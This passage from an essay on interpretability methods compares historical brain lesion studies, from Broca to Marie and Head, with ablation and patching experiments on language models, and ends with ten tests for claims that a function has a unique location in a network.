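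Swapping also has a weakness when the task comes from another domain, such as arithmetic. The two versions of a sum have the same grammar, so neurons that register grammar have nearly the same activation on both, and swapping their values changes almost nothing even if the model needs them to read the sum. The results from zeroing neurons are more useful here, because they show that the model could lose its language neurons and still reason almost as well as before. AlKhamissi and colleagues lacked this evidence, but Han and colleagues disabled a much smaller share of the parts they examined, and their model could still read.

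The evidence is weaker for social reasoning. Across all six models, swapping the social reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, a difference that was not statistically significant. The boundaries between domains also depend on how many neurons the researcher selects. Swapping the top 5 percent of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43 points on tasks in the same domain and 17 points on tasks in other domains.

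Some of the overlap may also come from the form of the answers. Han and colleagues scored the neurons at the last token before the answer. A neuron that helps write numbers would rank highly there for many arithmetic tasks, even if it did no arithmetic. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share one prompt template. They checked that similar meanings in the prompts do not explain the overlap, but that check does not cover similar answers.

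Han and colleagues' results support the view that specialisation is a matter of degree. Even two tasks in the same domain shared fewer than half of their selected neurons. When the researchers set the neurons selected for one task to zero, the model lost less than 9 points on related tasks, so most of what it needed for those tasks must have been in other neurons.

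## How far the comparison between brains and networks holds

The neurologists and the network researchers made several of the same mistakes with very different tools. Some of the newer tools let researchers avoid a mistake that Broca could not have avoided in 1861, but others create problems that neurologists never had with their patients.

### Errors that recur

Broca had evidence from two patients that something in the tissue they had lost was necessary for speech, but he went on to call one convolution the seat of speech. Pierre Marie criticized that inference, then made the same kind himself when he assigned articulation to his quadrilateral, where damage may only have cut passing fibres. Researchers who traced facts to the middle layers of language models made a related mistake when they treated a successful edit as evidence of where the model had stored the fact. Anyone who concludes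 from the removal of 18 Lion King neurons that a model solves the riddle in those neurons makes the same mistake.

Marie noticed that the brain regions that matter for speech can fail together, because one artery supplies most of them. Researchers' methods can also affect several parts of a network at once. Causal tracing usually restores several neighbouring layers together, and setting a language-selective unit to zero also removes what earlier layers contributed through that unit.

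Lichtheim's diagram assigned each language centre a function before anyone knew what the tissue did. The name "knowledge neurons" likewise assigned a function to parts of a network too early. In one small replication, many of these neurons favoured common function words regardless of the fact. The researchers who lesioned language models to imitate aphasia started with the names of Broca and Wernicke and looked for damage to match. Henry Head dropped the old names when he attacked the diagram makers, but he defined his own four types of aphasia partly by tests that healthy people also failed.

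Lichtheim could explain almost any mixed case by adding another cut, and Broca's defenders could explain a patient who went on speaking by supposing he was left-handed. Wang and colleagues also added eight backup heads to the circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence, but this was more reasonable because they had seen the backups take over and then tested whether each one mattered. Adding a part is a mistake when the only evidence for it is the exception it explains. Researchers who give each wording of a task its own circuit risk making this mistake, since an account with enough circuits will fit any set of prompts.

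### The differences

| | Brain injuries | Interventions on networks | Effect on the historical warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of the damage | follows arteries or bullets; often unknown until autopsy | exactly the parts the researcher chose | weakens it |
| Repetition | one injury per patient, with no way back | reversible, and repeatable thousands of times on the same model | weakens it |
| Controls | no patient with equal damage at a random place | as many random groups as the researcher wants | weakens it, if the control is strict |
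| Connections | dissected after death or estimated from scans | every weight is visible | weakens it a little |
| State after the damage | abnormal, and outside the physician's control | may be one the model never reaches in use, but the researcher can choose another | strengthens it for crude ablation |
| Compensation | usually takes weeks or longer | happens within the same run | strengthens it |
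| The same site elsewhere | people share a broad anatomy | may differ each time someone trains the model | strengthens it |

A careful researcher can therefore show that a part of a network is necessary while avoiding most of the flaws in Broca's evidence. His example is a more serious warning about claims that no other part could do the same work, or that the same part does it in other models.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

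Exact lesions and a complete wiring diagram don't guarantee a sensible answer about where a function is located. Jonas and Kording (2017) had both in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, where they simulated all 3,510 transistors of the chip that ran the Atari games console. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

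Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Because some removals stopped only one game, an investigator could have concluded that a particular transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple operations, such as adding two digits, that one game needed while starting up and another did not.

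Recording the activity of the chip's transistors was no more helpful. A few switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, as a neuron in the visual system might, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had any direct role in setting that brightness.

The chip does have blocks with separate functions, such as doing arithmetic, decoding instructions and holding numbers. The lesions did not reveal them because starting a game uses many of these blocks at once. More precise damage would not have helped, because the problem was how the experimenters had divided up the chip's behaviour. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Network researchers can come closer to isolating one operation than neurologists can, for example by comparing two prompts that differ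 only in which name occurs twice.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, which has much more redundancy. Language models have redundancy too: Roll and colleagues could damage any single layer of a model with 7 billion weights without causing detectable symptoms of aphasia. In the chip, by contrast, 44 percent of the transistors were each indispensable to all three games. Removing one part at a time will therefore tend to suggest too many centres in a chip and too few in a language model.

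### Random controls and the dead salmon

Random controls may be the network researcher's greatest advantage, but a researcher who uses only one random group could badly misjudge the effect of random damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed random attention heads from Pythia 1B, an open language model, taking as many from each layer as the group under study contained. The test gave 36.05 percent for the original random group, but an average of 8 percent for eight others. Further experiments did not explain the difference.

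Testing many parts of a brain or a network can also produce false positives. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The same can happen with a small language model that has 144 attention heads. If all the heads are irrelevant to a task and each has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, about seven will pass.

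In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) looked for sentiment in an untrained version of BERT with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main patterns of activation correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple classifier could predict sentiment from the layers' activations better than chance. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn to recognise words such as "awful".

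The result is most relevant to evidence like that for the sentiment neuron, where a classifier predicts something from a network's activations. It is less relevant to ablation, because a network with random weights has no ability that ablation could remove. But Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods that use interventions to match an algorithm to a network can find a match in a random network.

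They recommend running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only results that exceed the copy's. For classifiers, this removed some of the false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this test "a very low bar", and passing it would not settle where a function is. Even an exact measurement of how much a component affects the answer does not locate the function there if another pathway could also produce that answer.

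### Abnormal states and instant repair

Zero ablation can leave a network in an abnormal state, as it did in Yavuz's study of questions about capital cities, and a fresh injury can do the same to a brain. A physician has to wait for that state to pass, but a network researcher can immediately try more natural values than zero and compare the results. Abnormal states are therefore a reason for caution only about studies that rely on one crude form of ablation.

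Compensation makes damage harder to detect in a language model than in a brain. A neurologist who sees someone soon after an injury to Broca's area can usually tell that they have lost something. In a language model, parts like the backup heads in the name circuit take over before the model produces its next word, so there is no similar period in which to observe the loss.

The researcher can prevent this by holding the other parts at their normal activity, which nobody can do to a patient. But anyone who wants to remove an ability needs to know what the model can do when its other parts are free to compensate. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists and AI researchers, give self-repair as one reason that finding a cause inside a model may not be enough to fix the model.

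### The same task in retrained models

Neurologists could combine evidence from many patients because human brains have broadly the same layout. Broca's eight cases from 1863 would have meant little if the third frontal convolution had different functions in Leborgne and Lelong. Researchers have much less reason to assume that neural networks share a layout. Training starts from random weights, and a different random start can lead to a different arrangement.

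He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, measured how much the arrangement varies across ten versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All ten did the name task with 91 to 99 percent accuracy. For pairs of prompts that called for different names, the researchers copied the output of one or more heads at the last word from the first prompt's run into the second's. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer more than 90 percent of the time.

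| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (the smallest set found) | 1 |

Each model has 144 heads, and the researchers tested all 10,296 pairs in each of the three models that needed three heads. The cut-off of 90 percent is arbitrary, and a model whose best head succeeded 89 percent of the time would count as needing two. But the cut-off cannot explain the whole difference between models, because the best single head was enough for 99.4 percent of prompts in one model and only 23.6 percent in another.

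The arrangement also changed while a single model was training. In the run that He, Wu and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 to the end, while the share of prompts for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest sufficient set they found changed size twelve times. A claim about where a model does something may therefore stop being true after further training, even if the model's behavior stays the same.

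In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough by this test. This is compatible with the circuit of 26 heads because a late head's output already contains the results of earlier computation. Five other models with the same design needed only two heads each, and in each model only one pair was enough. This comes closer to identifying a unique location than most published results do, but it rules out only other pairs. A group of three or more different heads might also be enough.

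Other parts of a model vary less. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 designs of small language model, most 50 times and the largest five times. They recorded which earlier words each attention head read from on 100 prompts, then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. A score of 1 means the two heads read from the same words in the same proportions. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The running total that all the layers add to was much more stable than the heads. A model trained with weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights from growing large, was also much more stable.

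These scores compare where heads attend, not what they do with the information, so two heads with a low score could still perform the same function. Bali and colleagues also found that, in the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. This is a problem for localisation because researchers are likely to report important heads.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit. Their parts might do the same job, sit at the same depth, appear at the same time in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights. An attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so a label like "head 9.9" doesn't identify the matching head in another model. Trott looked for heads that read mainly from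 the previous word in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine seeds each. These heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably, so the kind of part seems to recur more reliably than its location.

The contrast between brains and networks depends partly on scale. He, Achterberg and colleagues point out that even small circuits of real neurons can perform the same function with very different patterns of connection. People have broadly the same large brain regions, but nobody expects the same neuron to do the same job in two people. A claim about one attention head in one model is more like a claim about a small group of cells in one person than a claim about a lobe.

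A claim about one model can still be worth making. Every copy of GPT-2 small has the same weights, so a finding about one copy is true of them all, whereas a neurologist can't assume that a finding about one patient's brain is true of everyone's.

### Locations and explanations

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that explaining a mechanism requires identifying its parts, saying what each one does, and showing how they work together to produce the behaviour. They object to treating a location as an explanation, and say that too many researchers who study networks stop once they have found parts that affect the answer.

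*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) illustrates the complaint with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and picks out the few whose only fault is in the video display. All of these have a damaged video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video. Unlike the discoverer of a Donkey Kong transistor, she has found a part that is specialised for the function she named, but she still does not know how it works.

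As evidence from brain research, Vilas and colleagues say that scientists had long known where the speech circuits were, but understood them better only after Hickok and Poeppel proposed a series of processing steps in 2007. Poeppel also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Vilas, so its assessment of his work is not independent. For networks, Vilas and colleagues use the example of fact editing. They suggest that causal tracing may have been a poor guide to editing because researchers had assigned a function to the middle layers without working out the steps of recall. Later work by Guo and colleagues supports them, since edits to the layers where a model looks up a fact lasted better than edits guided by tracing.

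Knowing where a function is located can be useful even without an explanation of how it works. A surgeon who knows which tissue a patient needs for speech can avoid it, even with no theory of what the tissue does. Vilas and colleagues are right that locating a function does not amount to understanding it, but that is no reason to reject a well-tested claim about its location.

### Is neuroscience a useful guide?

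He, Achterberg and colleagues want network researchers to borrow methods and ways of thinking from brain science. They recommend neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, computes sums. Its procedure is to add the last digits first and carry, and its parts can be gears or electronic circuits. They think most research on networks examines the parts and explains too little about the other two levels. The chip experiment supports their view, because its mistake was to treat starting Donkey Kong as a single function.

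Some of the borrowed methods need care. He, Achterberg and colleagues rightly recommend double dissociation as stronger evidence than a single deficit, but small networks without separate mechanisms can also produce one. They also report that scientists can read many kinds of information from neurons all over the mouse brain, and that this does not show that the neurons use it. Likewise, reading sentiment from a language model's activations does not show that the model uses it.

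They add a reason why functions might be harder to locate in networks than in brains. Learning in the brain may depend more on local signals, which could encourage separate modules, whereas the usual training method adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce one overall error. This is speculation, and Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for language and for several kinds of reasoning, which suggests that ordinary training can produce some specialisation.

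Alan Smeaton, a computer scientist, is more sceptical. In *Understanding Foundation Models* (2024), he finds "almost no guidance" for network research in a century of neuroscience. He points out that synapses, the connections between brain cells, involve complex chemistry and keep changing, while a model's weights change only during training. He also estimates that the largest language model of the time had 0.3 percent as many connections as a brain.

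These are good reasons not to assume that a finding about brains will hold for networks, but weaker reasons to ignore the history of lesion studies. In both brains and networks, showing that a part is necessary for a function does not show that the part performs it. Fixed weights even make lesions easier to interpret, because the model does not change between tests. Smeaton also starts his history in 1924, with the first recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and so leaves out the dispute from Broca to Marie.

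The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman argues in The Transmitter's *Trading places* (2026) that interventions can link a function to the wrong part of a network, and that this should worry neuroscientists as much as machine-learning researchers. He also cites proofs that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case. Even 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10^43 sets, far too many to test.

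But the worst case may not be typical, and narrower claims are much easier to test. He, Wu and colleagues examined 223 claims that a small number of heads was sufficient for a task, in seven models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They confirmed 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. Confirming such a claim requires only one set of heads that works. Ruling out every smaller set takes more interventions, between 100,000 and 300,000 when the researchers had to test all the pairs in a model. Gershman's pessimism therefore applies much more to claims of uniqueness than to claims of sufficiency.

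### Tests for a unique locus

A claim that a model performs a function in only one neuron or circuit should pass the following tests.

1. *Intact systems pass the task, and the measurement is reliable.* Many of Head's tests did not meet the first condition. A network researcher also needs enough prompts. With only 100, the usual method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time in the work of He, Wu and colleagues, and with 2,000 it still did so 16 percent of the time.

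2. *The claim rules something out in advance.* Lichtheim's diagram stopped doing so once he allowed several cuts at the same time. The researcher should say beforehand which results would count against the proposed location.

3. *The damage is limited to the named part.* Broca missed the deeper damage in Lelong's brain, and a network researcher can similarly overlook signals that were only passing through an ablated part.

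4. *The part and its neighbours can fail separately.* Marie's argument about the artery shows why more cases of the same kind are no substitute for this.

5. *Other abilities survive.* The researchers who disabled language-selective units did not check this. The comparison should include many random groups, and some that do as much general damage as the chosen one.

6. *The effect appears on new material.* The lesions that imitated Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia almost never did so on other prompts.

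7. *The part carries the relevant information.* The neurons that Yavuz selected for questions about capital cities passed several other checks but failed this one.

8. *The original ability does not survive somewhere else.* After edits guided by causal tracing, retraining brought back many of the athletes' original sports, so a changed answer is not enough.

9. *The function has the same location in retrained models, if the claim is about more than one model.* The name task needed one head in some versions of Pythia-160M and at least three in others.

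10. *No other group of parts can do the work.* The backup heads in the name circuit show the need for this, as do the separate groups of neurons that Yavuz found for questions like the Lion King riddle. The researcher has to look for substitutes throughout the model, including groups that come into use only after the named part has gone.
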